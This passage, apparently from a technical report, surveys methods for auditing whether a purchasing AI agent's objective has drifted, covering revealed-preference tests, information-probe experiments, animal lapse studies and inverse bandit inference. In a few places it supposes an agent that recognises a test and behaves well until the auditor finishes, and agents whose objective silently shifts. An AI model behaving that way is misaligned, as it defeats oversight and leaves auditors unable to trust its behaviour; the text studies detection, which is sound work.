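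The objection mostly does not apply to the Swait–Louviere test. Hess and Rose exempt analyses that tie precision to something the researcher can observe, such as membership of a known group, and a comparison of one agent across two dated periods does this. They warn that unmodelled variation in tastes can still distort the estimate of precision. This could happen with a Thompson sampler, whose orders within one period reflect several sampled guesses. The objection applies fully to an auditor who pools 50 agents and concludes from a model with random precision that they differ only in how randomly they choose. Fitting each agent separately, before and after a known date, avoids that problem if each has made enough choices.

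### Afriat's theorem

Another approach, which economists call revealed preference, tests whether any fixed objective could explain the agent's purchases, without assuming a form for the noise. It applies when an agent divides a budget among goods whose prices vary, and assumes only that the agent always wants more and picks the best bundle it can afford.

Suppose the purchasing agent has $10 a month. In the first month, A charges $1 a part and B charges $2, and the agent buys two parts from A and four from B. In the second month the prices swap, and it buys four from A and two from B. The second bundle would have cost only $8 at the first month's prices, so the agent could have bought it then and must have preferred the first. The first bundle would also have cost $8 at the second month's prices, so by then the agent must have preferred the second, and no fixed objective of this kind fits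 both months.

Afriat's theorem generalises the argument to any number of purchases. Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, state it for a record of prices pₜ and bundles xₜ. A fixed utility function (the economists' counterpart of a reward function) can explain the whole record if and only if there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ that satisfy

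uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

for every pair of times s and t. Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought at time t, λₜ is the value of an extra dollar at that time, and pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) is how much more the other bundle would have cost. A computer can check these inequalities by linear programming. In the example they require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, so each utility would have to be lower than the other. When a solution does exist, it also provides a utility function that fits the record:

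u(x) = minₜ [uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ)]

An equivalent condition is the generalised axiom of revealed preference. If the agent bought bundle 1 when it could have afforded bundle 2, bundle 2 when it could have afforded bundle 3, and so on up to bundle k, then bundle 1 must have cost at least as much as bundle k when the agent bought bundle k.

The exact test is too strict for an agent that explores. One trial purchase from an unfamiliar supplier can violate the condition, so a violation does not distinguish drift from exploration. The test can also be too lenient when prices and spending never change. An agent could then move all its purchases from B to A without a violation, because a buyer who was indifferent between all bundles of equal cost might do the same. The auditor therefore needs prices that vary enough to make different bundles affordable at different times.

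### Finding when the utility function changed

Aprem and Krishnamurthy extend the theorem to an agent whose utility function changes once, at an unknown time τ. Before τ, the agent maximises some function v(x). From τ onwards it maximises v(x) + α · x, where α contains a positive number for each good. In other words, each part from a given supplier becomes worth a fixed amount more. The inequalities before τ are the same as Afriat's, with v in place of u. From τ onwards they become

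vₛ ≤ vₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) − α · (xₛ − xₜ)

and no element of α may exceed λₜ times the good's price. The auditor tries each possible τ and looks for a solution. The smallest α that works gives a minimum size for the change. A solution shows that a change of this form could explain the record, but a poor explanation may pass too when there are few purchases. Any change outside this form, such as a gradual one, may have no solution at all.

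For noisy data, they allow the inequalities to fail by a small amount Φ and estimate τ as the time that minimises the Φ required. They then test whether noise alone could account for that Φ, assuming the recorded purchases contain independent Gaussian errors. The method therefore needs a noise model, though it still makes no assumption about the shape of v. Its null hypothesis is that the model with a change is correct, so accepting it does not show that anything changed. To show that, the auditor must also reject a fixed utility function, using a similar test that Krishnamurthy and Hoiles published in 2012.

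In 1,000 simulations with two goods, Aprem and Krishnamurthy compared their method with a version of CUSUM that was given the utility functions from before and after the change and only had to detect when the change happened. They describe the two methods' performance as comparable, given that theirs assumes much less.

Aprem and Krishnamurthy's real example comes from a 2005 game in which players traded imaginary shares in technologies, guided by how often people searched for each one on Yahoo. They treated the search counts for Wi-Fi and WiMAX, two wireless technologies, as prices, and the average share prices as the quantities bought. No fixed utility function fitted all of 1 to 29 April, but one fitted the period up to 17 April. Using their method, they dated the change to 18 April and attributed it to a rise in the value of WiMAX, which matched Intel's announcement of a WiMAX chip. This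 evidence is encouraging but thin, because it rests on one event and 29 days, and share prices are an odd stand-in for quantities that an agent chooses.

They also studied 7,605 YouTube videos over 15 periods, but tested only whether the pattern of views was consistent with maximising some utility function. That analysis gives no evidence on whether the method can find changes.

### Data for a fair comparison

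The Swait–Louviere test, like the ratio of log-odds, normally needs at least three suppliers. Two can be enough if their prices and delivery times vary separately, because the auditor can then compare the weights the agent gives to price and speed.

The descriptions of the options must mean the same thing in both periods. If supplier A raises its price and the auditor's model identifies suppliers only by name, a cost-conscious agent will appear to have changed its preferences. Including the price in the model solves this if the price varied enough for the auditor to estimate its effect. A similar problem arises when current choices affect later situations. The log-odds then reflect long-term value, so a change in the environment can alter them even if the agent's preferences stay the same.

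Distinguishing a change in preferences from a change in randomness takes somewhat more data than detecting that choices changed at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting the changed objective at the 5% level, the auditor would need about 190 independent orders per period, compared with about 150 to detect the fall in A's share. Detecting a change in the objective half as large would take roughly four times as many orders. If the agent chose one supplier for ten orders at a time, the typical z of 2.9 from 200 orders would fall to about 0.9.

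## Giving the agent information and watching whether it settles

A significant preference statistic would not prove that the purchasing agent's objective had changed, because directed exploration can also shift the ratio of log-odds. An auditor who can intervene can test this more directly by giving the agent the information it might be looking for. If the agent was ordering from C to find out how good C is, a report on C's quality removes that reason, but the report should make little difference if the agent has come to value something else about C.

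### What the agent should do once it knows

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) formalise this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. By their definition, an agent intends an outcome if a different action would become just as good for the agent once that action was also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. They imagine Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were going to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. For the purchasing agent, the outcome is learning C's quality and the different action is ordering from A.

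Ward and colleagues prove that an observer can identify an agent's intentions from changes in its behaviour alone, if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only when it benefits. They also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack, the model told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended aspirin, which suggests that the purpose of its first answer was to get help. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses the same definition to build benchmarks for language models.

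Suppose the purchasing agent explores only to learn and knows that A is worth 2. It believes that C has a 10% chance of being worth 5 and is otherwise worth 0, and that one order would reveal which. C's expected value is 0.5, so a trial order loses 1.5 on average compared with ordering A. If C turns out to be good, each later order gains 3. With n orders left after the trial, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 3 × n = 0.3n, so the agent should try C only if n is more than 5. The figures for the purchasing agent in this section are original calculations.

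If the auditor shows the agent that C is worth 0, the agent has nothing to gain from trying C and should stay with A. If the auditor shows that C is worth 5, the agent should move all its orders to C permanently, and this would suggest that its objective hasn't changed. The auditor should therefore check whether the agent's choices follow the information, even if the agent doesn't return to A.

### Rats that err on easy trials

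People who study animal behaviour have a similar problem. Well-trained animals make occasional errors, called lapses, even when the right answer is obvious. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* (Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues, 2021) compares three explanations for lapses in rats. Under the inattention model, a rat sometimes misses the signal and guesses. Under the fixed error model, it slips or chooses at random on a constant fraction of trials, like an epsilon-greedy agent. Under the exploration model, it perceives the signal but sometimes tries the other option, and does so more often when it is less certain what each option is worth.

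Their rats heard a series of clicks, saw a series of flashes, or both, for about a second. A rat earned a drop of water by going to the right-hand port if the rate was above 12.5 per second and to the left-hand port if it was below. The researchers fitted each rat's choices with the curve

P(right) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × Φ((x − μ) / σ)

where x is the rate, μ is the rat's dividing line, σ is its sensory noise and Φ is the same normal function as in the formula for Thompson sampling. The lapse rates are γ for very slow series and λ for very fast ones. They are the errors that remain however clear the evidence is.

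Across 17 rats, the total lapse rate averaged 6% with clicks and flashes together, 17% with flashes alone and 21% with clicks alone. A fixed error rate cannot explain these differences, but inattention could, because a rat might notice two signals more easily than one. To test this, the researchers added trials in which the clicks indicated the answer but the flashes always came at 12 per second, which was so close to the dividing line that they were nearly useless. These trials were as noticeable as the ordinary combined ones but left the rat less certain. The inattention model predicts the same lapse rate on both, but the rats lapsed more when the flashes were uninformative. Only five rats took part in this comparison, and four showed the pattern the exploration model predicts.

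Pisupati and colleagues then changed the reward at the right-hand port only, from 24 microlitres of water to 36 for three rats and to 16 for another three. The larger reward reduced lapses on fast series, the smaller one increased them, and lapses on slow series stayed the same, as the exploration model predicts. Rats that guess when they miss the signal should favour the port with more water, which would change lapses on both fast and slow series, while a fixed error rate would change neither. On other trials, a light showed the rats which port held the water, and they were almost always right regardless of the change in reward.

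The reward experiment is weaker evidence of learning than it may seem. If a rat follows the Boltzmann formula and the wrong port pays nothing, its lapse rate is 1 / [1 + exp(β × reward)]. A rat that lapses on 10% of fast series when the reward is 24 microlitres would lapse on about 4% at 36 microlitres and 19% at 16, while its lapse rate on slow series would not change. These changes would occur even if β were constant and the rat had nothing left to learn. The experiment therefore shows that lapses depend on value, and the evidence that rats explore in order to learn comes mainly from the trials that varied uncertainty.

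### Monkeys that learn most when they lapse most

Ebitz, Sleezer and colleagues (2019), in *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses*, asked whether lapses are associated with better learning. Two macaques chose among three pictures that differed in colour and shape. One colour or shape earned a reward until the monkey had made 15 correct choices, and then the rule changed without warning.

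Sessions with more lapses tended to show more learning, the opposite of what we would expect if lapses came from fatigue or boredom. Over 147 sessions, the lapse rate correlated at 0.44 with a measure of how strongly each outcome affected the next choice. Before the monkeys began a course of cocaine, sessions with more lapses just before a rule change had fewer errors of sticking to the old rule just after it, with a correlation of −0.52 over 89 sessions.

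A session's overall lapse rate predicted how much the monkeys stuck to an old rule better than their lapses under that particular rule did. This is evidence against the explanation that they had failed to learn some of the rules, which would have caused lapses and left them no old rule to stick to. Fatigue does not fit well either, because the monkeys made more errors as a session went on but a smaller share of these errors were lapses. Their lapses also seemed to be aimed at learning. They changed only one feature of the previous choice 1.7 times as often as chance would produce, and changing only one feature reveals more about which feature had earned the last reward.

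A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between sessions, and the link between lapses and sticking to old rules was not significant for the monkey with fewer early sessions. Weeks of cocaine use reduced lapses and made both monkeys stick to old rules more. This supports a common cause, although a drug could affect the two behaviours separately.

The monkeys lapsed when they had mastered the current rule and exploring had no immediate benefit. Ebitz and colleagues call this tonic exploration and suggest that it saves an animal from working out when exploring is worthwhile. An artificial agent with a similar habit would keep trying other suppliers after receiving full information, so an auditor could not treat its failure to settle as proof of drift.

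### Apparent lapses that come from earlier trials

Some lapses may involve no exploration. Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, analysed 152 rats that had to choose the side on which they heard more clicks. In their model, evidence moves a running total from a starting point towards one of two boundaries, and the rat chooses the side whose boundary the total reaches first. Past choices and rewards move the starting point. If it is very close to the left boundary, the rat may choose left even when the evidence for the right is strong. Averaged over many trials, such choices look like random lapses, although they depend partly on the rat's recent history.

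Adding this effect improved the model's fit for 147 of the 152 rats. In a separate experiment, six rats could respond whenever they liked, and their errors were faster than their correct choices. The model predicts this because a starting point near the wrong boundary leaves less distance to cover. On average, however, about 17% of lapses varied with the previous trial's outcome, so history is probably only a partial explanation.

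The model offers an alternative to exploration because it also produces more apparent lapses when sensory noise is higher. This weakens the earlier rat study's argument from uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues did not vary reward size, so they did not test whether their model could explain the one-sided effect. Pisupati and colleagues also found that lapses depended on the previous trial's outcome, which they interpreted as continued learning about the value of each port. Both explanations may be partly right, since a rat that thinks the world is changing has reason to let recent outcomes affect its choices.

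An auditor can check for this by grouping the purchasing agent's orders by the previous order and its result. If orders from C mostly follow late deliveries from A, the agent may be reacting to the delays. A language model agent usually has its recent orders in its context and might also continue a pattern it finds there. To control for this, the auditor can start every copy of the agent from the same saved history, then repeat the test with the recent orders removed.

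### Varying how many choices remain

New information is worth less when there are fewer chances to use it. The Horizon Task uses this fact to measure exploration, and Wang and Wilson's experiment with slot machines was a version of it. A person first makes four forced choices, which show them either two results from each machine or three from one and one from the other. They then make either one or six free choices. Researchers compare the first free choice in the one-choice and six-choice games because the person has the same information at that point in both.

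A person who has only one free choice cannot benefit from learning. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* uses this condition as a baseline to control for how much each person likes or avoids ambiguity, and for ordinary variability in behaviour. An auditor needs the same baseline because an agent might prefer unfamiliar suppliers for reasons unrelated to learning.

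Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, combined data from 1,392 people who had done the task. The standard model gives the probability of choosing option a over option b as

P(a) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(ΔR + α × ΔI + B) / η)]

Here ΔR is the difference in average reward so far. ΔI is 1 if the person knows less about a, −1 if they know less about b, and 0 if they know the same amount about both. The information bonus α measures directed exploration. The noise η is the inverse of choice precision, and B is a constant preference for one side.

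For an auditor, B can represent a lasting preference for one supplier. Suppose η is 1, and α and B are 0. The agent then picks the less familiar supplier 27% of the time when it looks worse by 1 and 73% of the time when it looks better by 1. Raising the information bonus α to 1 changes these figures to 50% and 88%, while doubling the noise η instead changes them to 38% and 62%. Drift towards the less familiar supplier could look identical to an information bonus. The auditor can tell them apart by changing which supplier is less familiar, because only an information bonus would then switch to favouring the other supplier.

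As in Wang and Wilson's study, people showed more directed and random exploration when they had six free choices than when they had one. Neural networks predicted the first free choice correctly about 81% of the time when it was the only one and 73% when five more followed. Choices became more predictable over the six, although even the last was less predictable than a single free choice. Random exploration can therefore also fade near the end of a task. To identify directed exploration, the auditor has to check that the extra choices went to the less familiar option.

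Language models may explore less over time for another reason. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that they explore more than people at the start of a task and less towards the end. If this is only a habit of experimenting early, it would happen regardless of how many choices remained. Comparing the first free choice under different horizons avoids this problem.

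### A probe for the purchasing agent

An auditor who can run copies of the agent in a simulated market could combine these ideas as follows:

1. Start every copy from the same saved state. Tell some copies that A has closed, and check that they stop ordering from it. If they do not, the agent may ignore information in general and the probe will reveal little.
2. Give a random half of the remaining copies a reliable quality record for every supplier, and give the others an irrelevant message of the same length.
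3. Offer the same choice repeatedly, and check whether later orders use the results of earlier ones.
4. Tell some copies that this is their last order and others that 50 more will follow, then compare their next order.
5. Make a different supplier uncertain, for example by reporting that B has moved to a new factory.
6. Offer a detailed report on a supplier from which the agent can never order, for a small fee. The report is informative but worthless under the stated objective.

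To detect a return of A's share to 67%, the auditor would again need about 150 independent orders in each group, which means about 150 copies per group if each places one order. The table gives the predictions for an agent whose new objective does not depend on the information supplied.

| Intervention | Random exploration | Directed exploration | Objective drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quality record confirms that A is best | Unusual orders continue | Unusual orders stop | Unusual orders continue |
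| A quality record shows that C is best | Most orders move to C, with some random exceptions | Orders move to C and stay there | Little change |
| B becomes more uncertain | No extra orders for B in particular | More orders for B | No change |
| Only one order remains | No change if the randomness is fixed; less randomness if it adapts | No orders placed only to learn | No change |
| Results of trial orders arrive | Later choices improve if the agent learns | Later choices improve | Later choices improve only by the new objective |
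| A worthless report is on sale | Occasional purchases by chance | No purchase if exploration serves the objective | A purchase only if the report serves the new objective |

An agent with a built-in novelty bonus may buy the worthless report even though its objective has not changed, like the agent in Viteri and colleagues' example that watched a display for ever. The first row also shows that supplying information alone cannot separate drift from random exploration, so the auditor needs either the second row or the tests from the previous section to do that.

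### Agents that do not respond as expected

Language model agents often leave useful information unused. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments where agents worked. In 97.5% of runs on a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that would return the full solution, but it called the command in only 0.5% of runs. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, agents found the solution in about 80% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%. More reasoning and fewer tools made them more likely to use it. Some agents may have avoided the planted solution because using it looked like cheating, but an auditor still can't assume that an agent has taken in everything it has read.

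An agent may also settle without having learned anything. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had agents choose between two peers for 50 rounds, and repeated this 30 times. The agents tended to pick one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs that peer was the worse one. Stable choices are therefore weak evidence of successful exploration unless the agent settles on whichever option the information favours.

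Purchases of the worthless report need a baseline, because language models seek help even when doing so is sure to lower their score. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), models could answer a question themselves or consult an expert. At the highest penalty for consulting, a correct answer from the expert scored −0.5, while a model's own wrong answer scored 0. Seven open-weight models still consulted the expert on 21% to 94% of questions. An auditor should compare the agent's purchases of the worthless report with those of the original agent, and treat only an increase as a sign of change.

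How the information is presented also matters. When You and colleagues gave the models an accuracy and a cost in a numerical task, the models chose the better action 59% to 69% of the time. When given the expected score of each action, they did so 83% to 99.7% of the time. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) likewise reports that stating prior probabilities helps an agent weigh exploration against its cost. The auditor should therefore give the purchasing agent an expected value for each supplier instead of delivery records. But in one setting, score tables lowered three models' accuracy by 6 to 36 percentage points, while unrelated text had a much smaller effect. To check whether numbers alone disturb the agent's choices, the auditor could give a third group of copies similar figures for suppliers they cannot use.

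Asking the agent why it ordered from C is a poor substitute for the probe. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but the strength of their stated intent to explore did not track how much information they gained.

Even a clear response to information can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when Ward and colleagues asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the model recognise the instructions or give more weight to avoiding harm, though a naive reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. An auditor's report on C could have a similar side effect, for example if the agent took it as a hint that the operator disapproved of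 C. The agent might also distrust the report, or recognise a test and return to A until the auditor had finished. Presenting the information as part of ordinary work and watching the agent for some time afterwards would reduce these risks, but a capable deceptive agent could still pass the test.

The hardest case is an agent whose new objective also gives it something to learn. Suppose its objective is now to minimise carbon emissions, and it is trying C to find out how clean C is. Its orders would respond to uncertainty and to the number of orders left, just as they would if it were exploring under its original objective. The auditor could supply one kind of information at a time. If a full record of quality and price changes nothing but a report on emissions ends the trial orders, the agent was probably looking for something outside its stated objective. This works only if the auditor thinks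 to test emissions. An auditor who cannot run copies of the agent has to look for the same responses in the existing record, by modelling how an agent with a fixed objective would have learned from what it saw.

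## Modelling an agent with a fixed objective that is still learning

An agent's choices can change permanently because it has learned something, even if its reward function stays the same. If supplier A delivers late for a month, a purchasing agent that has always valued punctuality will send more orders to supplier B. A model with fixed rewards and changing beliefs is therefore the main alternative to a model in which the rewards change. An auditor can fit both models to the existing record and compare them. The figures for the purchasing agent in this section are original calculations.

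### The inverse bandit problem

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a person who tries several desk layouts to find out what works. A robot that assumed the person already knew their own taste would mistake each experiment for a preference. In the inverse bandit problem, which formalises this, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and sees the payoff of each choice. An observer sees only the choices and has to infer the average payoffs.

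An observer who assumes that a learning agent already knows its best option can end up with worse estimates of the agent's payoffs than if it had ignored the agent's choices. Chan and colleagues simulated learners with four options and let an observer see five choices. They measured the log-density that the observer's inference gave to the true payoffs, on a scale where the observer's beliefs before seeing any choices score 0. For an epsilon-greedy learner, the correct model scored 0.49, while a model of an agent that already knew the best option and occasionally slipped scored −0.23. For a Thompson sampler, the scores were 0.02 and −0.23.

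The observer must also assume roughly the right learning rule. In another experiment, a simulated robot watched a learner's choices for 50 rounds and could overrule them. With an epsilon-greedy learner, a robot trained for that rule raised the total reward by 2.13 on average. Robots trained for four other learning rules lowered it by between 0.11 and 2.20, and one trained for an agent with nothing to learn lowered it by 3.95. Some mismatches were harmless, but an auditor who attributes a change to learning should say which learning rule would produce it.

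### Why exploration reveals the size of a gap

An agent that always orders from A shows that A is best, but not by how much. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) shows that an agent's behaviour while it is still learning can reveal how much better the best option is. The paper studies agents with low regret. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option, and it is low if it grows more slowly than the number of choices.

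Suppose the purchasing agent will place 10,000 orders with A and B, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It alternates between the suppliers until B's average payoff trails A's by more than

2 × √(2 ln 10,000 / n)

where n is the number of orders from each so far. It then drops B. An observer cannot see the averages but can see when the agent stopped using B. At that moment the difference had only just crossed the threshold, so the threshold is a good estimate of the gap. If the agent dropped B after 300 orders from each supplier, the gap is about 0.50. If it took 1,200 orders from each, the gap is about 0.25, because a closer comparison takes longer to settle.

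The same idea works for an agent that uses the upper confidence bound rule and never drops a supplier completely. The agent orders from B when B's average plus its bonus is higher than A's, and returns to A when the order reverses. Around the last switch, the gap must be close to the difference between the bonuses. If the bonus is √(2 ln 10,000 / n) and the agent has by then placed 9,000 orders with A and 62 with B, the bonuses are 0.05 and 0.55, and the gap is again about 0.50. Applying the elimination formula to those 62 orders would give an estimate of 1.09, which is impossible for payoffs between 0 and 1.

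Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on accuracy. For any such problem there is a similar one such that, in at least one of the two, every method of estimating an inferior option's payoff has

expected error ≥ (1/16) × min(1/√n, 1)

where n is now the expected number of times the agent chooses that option in the first problem. The agent itself cannot know an option better than its own samples allow, and the observer has less information than the agent. The estimators for the two learning rules come close to this limit, with errors that shrink like 1/√n apart from a logarithmic factor.

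With two options, an agent's regret is the number of times it tries the worse option multiplied by the gap in average reward between the two. An agent that learns efficiently tries the worse option less often, so an observer can learn less about its rewards from its choices. Halving the error in the observer's estimate would take about four times as many trials of the worse option. A longer record helps little, because a typical low-regret agent's trials of the worse option increase only with the logarithm of the total number of choices.

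Exploration reveals the gaps between payoffs only if the amount of exploration depends on the payoffs. An agent that tries suppliers at random for a fixed period and then commits to one reveals only which one it prefers. Total order counts are not enough either. Guo and colleagues show that an estimate based on the counts and a guessed constant does not converge on the true gap, however long the record. The observer has to use the timing of the choices and know the learning rule. If only the size of the bonus or threshold is unknown, the observer can still estimate the gaps up to a common scale and conclude, for example, that C is twice as far behind A as B is.

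These estimators assume a fixed objective, so they cannot detect drift by themselves. If the purchasing agent dropped B early because it no longer valued what B offers, the estimator would return a large gap, with no sign that the objective had changed.

### What an agent's reactions reveal

An auditor often sees more than the observer in the inverse bandit problem, because delivery logs record what happened after each order. Giles and Chan study an observer who sees outcomes but does not know how much the agent values them. In their simplest example, one action usually produces an apple and the other usually produces a banana. If each action instead produces either fruit half the time, an agent that knows this has no reason to prefer one action, so its choices do not show which fruit it prefers. An agent that is still learning these odds tends to repeat an action that produced an apple if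 it prefers apples, and to switch if it prefers bananas.

Learning can remove the ambiguity between reward functions that lead to the same settled behaviour. Giles and Chan constructed four such functions and simulated 500 runs. The observer became nearly certain of the true function by watching a learner with a precision of 5, but got no information from an agent that had nothing to learn. The four functions give different rewards along the way, so a learner reacts differently under each before it settles. Learners are not always more informative. In a small grid world, the learner revealed more than the settled agent at a precision of 2 but less at 10.

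The grid world also shows how the wrong assumption can harm inference. It had 25 possible reward functions, so the observer started with a probability of 4% for each. After 181 runs by a learner, an observer who assumed a fixed policy gave the true function a probability barely above 4%. The inferences were worst for the earliest runs and improved as the learner settled. An observer who assumed learning but had one parameter of the learning rule wrong usually did much better. When the parameter's true value was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true function at least 20%. This result is more encouraging than that of the robot experiment, probably because the observer had the right kind of learning rule with only one wrong number.

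### Inverse contextual bandits

In real settings, an agent's options differ from one decision to the next. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) describes each option by a list of features and assumes that the agent values the option by a weighted sum of those features. The agent does not know the right weights and learns them from payoffs that the observer cannot see. The observer tries to infer both the right weights and how the agent's beliefs about them changed over time.

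In their first model, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For each decision it draws a set of weights from those beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and then chooses by the Boltzmann formula. The fitting algorithm repeatedly samples possible payoffs, works out the beliefs they would have produced, and checks those beliefs against the recorded choices.

Their second model has no learning rule and assumes only that the average weights follow a random walk, like the underlying level in the earlier model of weekly orders. An auditor could fit this same model and call the weights a drifting reward function. The choices depend on the weights the agent acts on, and the model does not specify whether those weights moved because the agent learned or because its objective changed. Calling the weights beliefs is an interpretation, and the auditor needs other evidence to support it.

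Hüyük and colleagues applied the second model to American liver transplants between 1995 and 2020, using eight patient and organ features. Two blood measurements, INR and creatinine, were among the least important features in 2000 and gained importance over the following years. This matched the 2002 introduction of MELD, a score of liver disease severity that gives both a high weight. Their importance fell towards the end of the decade, as doctors increasingly used exceptions to the score. It rose again after a cap on exceptions in 2015, although the algorithm had no information about the cap or the earlier events.

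This is good evidence that the method can find real changes in behaviour, but it does not show that clinicians' beliefs changed. A new official score also changes what clinicians have to do, so the fitted weights would move the same way if everyone followed it without being convinced. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* cautions that the method does not identify an agent's real intentions. It also advises auditors to write down the dates and changes they expect beforehand, because searching the fitted weights for trends and explaining them afterwards would not be a valid use.

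Simulations with known answers show when each model works. For a Thompson sampler, the average error in the estimated weights was 0.140 with the Bayesian model and 0.178 with the random walk. For an agent that suddenly switched from equal weights to the right ones, the random walk's error was 0.150. The Bayesian model's was 0.234, barely better than the 0.238 from assuming equal weights throughout. In another test, with two sudden changes of policy, the random walk had an error of 0.308 and a model that divided the record into five periods with separate rewards had an error of 0.310. These two results are effectively tied, although the paper ranks the random walk first.

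### Discarding the early phase

An auditor who does not know the learning rule could wait until the agent has mostly finished learning. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026) discard the choices from an initial period and fit the rest as if the agent had settled. The discarded period must be long enough to keep exploratory choices from biasing the estimate, but short enough to leave sufficient data, because an estimate from few choices is noisy. Kong, Zhang and Shen prove that an observer who sees no payoffs can still achieve an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the amount of data.

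This discards the choices from which Guo and colleagues infer the gaps. It can still work because the options' features vary between decisions, so even a settled agent has to make new trade-offs. Two of the same researchers had earlier taken the opposite approach in *IBCB* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which fits the agent's whole learning history and assumes that the agent updates its policy in batches.

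Discarding the early phase is a serious problem for a drift audit because it also discards any drift in that phase. Suppose the purchasing agent places 1,000 orders and the auditor discards the first 300. If the agent's objective changed at order 200, all the remaining orders reflect the new objective. One reward function will fit them well, and the auditor may mistake it for the original objective. If the objective changed after order 600, the auditor would fit a single reward function to 300 orders under the old objective and 400 under the new one, and get a compromise between them.

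To find an early change, the auditor could compare the fitted rewards with the agent's written instructions, or fit a learning model to the first 300 orders. But a mismatch with the instructions may mean that the agent never had the intended objective, and the learning model may assume the wrong learning rule.

### Recovering the agent's own estimates

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the agent currently believes about the gaps, whether or not it is right. They start with agents that choose option a with probability

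q(a) = v( (m(a) − k) / σ(a) )

where m(a) is the agent's estimate of the option's value, σ(a) is its uncertainty, v is a known increasing function and k is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This rule approximates Thompson sampling. For normal beliefs, σ(a) depends on how often the agent has tried each option but not on the payoffs, so an observer who knows the agent's initial uncertainty and the payoff noise can calculate it. If the observer also knows the choice probabilities, the formula can be run backwards to give the gaps.

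With two suppliers and v equal to the normal function Φ, the estimated gap is

m(A) − m(B) = Φ⁻¹(q(A)) × [σ(A) + σ(B)]

Let the initial variance and the noise variance both be 1. After 99 orders from A and 24 from B, the standard deviations of the agent's estimates are 0.1 and 0.2. If the agent now chooses A 70% of the time, its estimated gap between A and B is about 0.16.

The estimated gap becomes more sensitive to measurement error as the agent settles. If the auditor measured B's share as 29.1% instead of 30%, the estimate would rise by only 0.008. If the auditor measured a 1% share as 0.1%, also an error of 0.9 percentage points, the estimate would rise from 0.70 to 0.93, an increase about 30 times as large. This is because a nearly certain agent behaves almost identically for many different gaps. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the agent picks an alternative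 to its usual favourite and both options have a reasonable probability. Such rounds become rarer as the agent learns.

A single choice does not reveal the probability behind it, so they also study agents that update their beliefs only between batches of choices. Each batch in their simulations contained 500 to 2,000 choices. Batches that large are unrealistic for many working agents, but an auditor with a saved copy of the agent could run it repeatedly from the same state. The method also gave usable estimates for Thompson sampling and two other rules that do not match the formula exactly, although in that test the method was given the exact choice probabilities.

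The auditor still cannot tell from the recovered gaps alone what caused them. If the agent's estimate of A falls, the auditor has to check whether A's deliveries justify the drop.

Agents in training offer another source of evidence, because each update changes the policy in a direction that depends on the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies policy-gradient learners, which adjust their policy's parameters directly to increase reward. The researchers grouped every 15 consecutive episodes, trained a copy of the policy on each group, and inferred the rewards from the differences between successive copies. In a grid of 49 squares, the first 750 of 5,000 episodes were enough to start recovering the shape of the reward function. The method requires a small, known learning rate and does not apply to a deployed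 agent whose parameters no longer change.

### Comparing changing beliefs with changing rewards

Without data on the agent's payoffs, an auditor can explain many shifts in behaviour as learning by assuming a convenient series of results. The auditor should therefore give both models the actual results, such as delivery dates, defects and prices, and score those results by the agent's original objective.

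A learning model then has to account for the size of each shift. Suppose the purchasing agent has kept its precision of 1 and started from its usual estimates of 2, 1 and 0. For A's share to fall from 67% to 51% with the other estimates unchanged, its estimate of A must fall to about 1.35. If that estimate is the average of 100 past deliveries, the fall would take 48 consecutive deliveries worth 0. If the agent instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, it would take only four. An auditor can check the log for those deliveries and use the agent's earlier reactions to help identify its learning rule.

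To compare the models on held-out choices, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Split the record by date. Fit a learner with fixed rewards and a model with changing rewards to the earlier part.
2. Fit a third model that learns but whose reward function may also change, since both can happen.
3. For each later order, let every model predict the probabilities of A, B and C from the orders and results before it.
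4. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities that each model gave to the suppliers the agent actually chose. The model with the highest total predicted best.

Holding out orders at random would be a mistake, because a flexible changing-reward model could fill each gap from the orders on either side without predicting anything.

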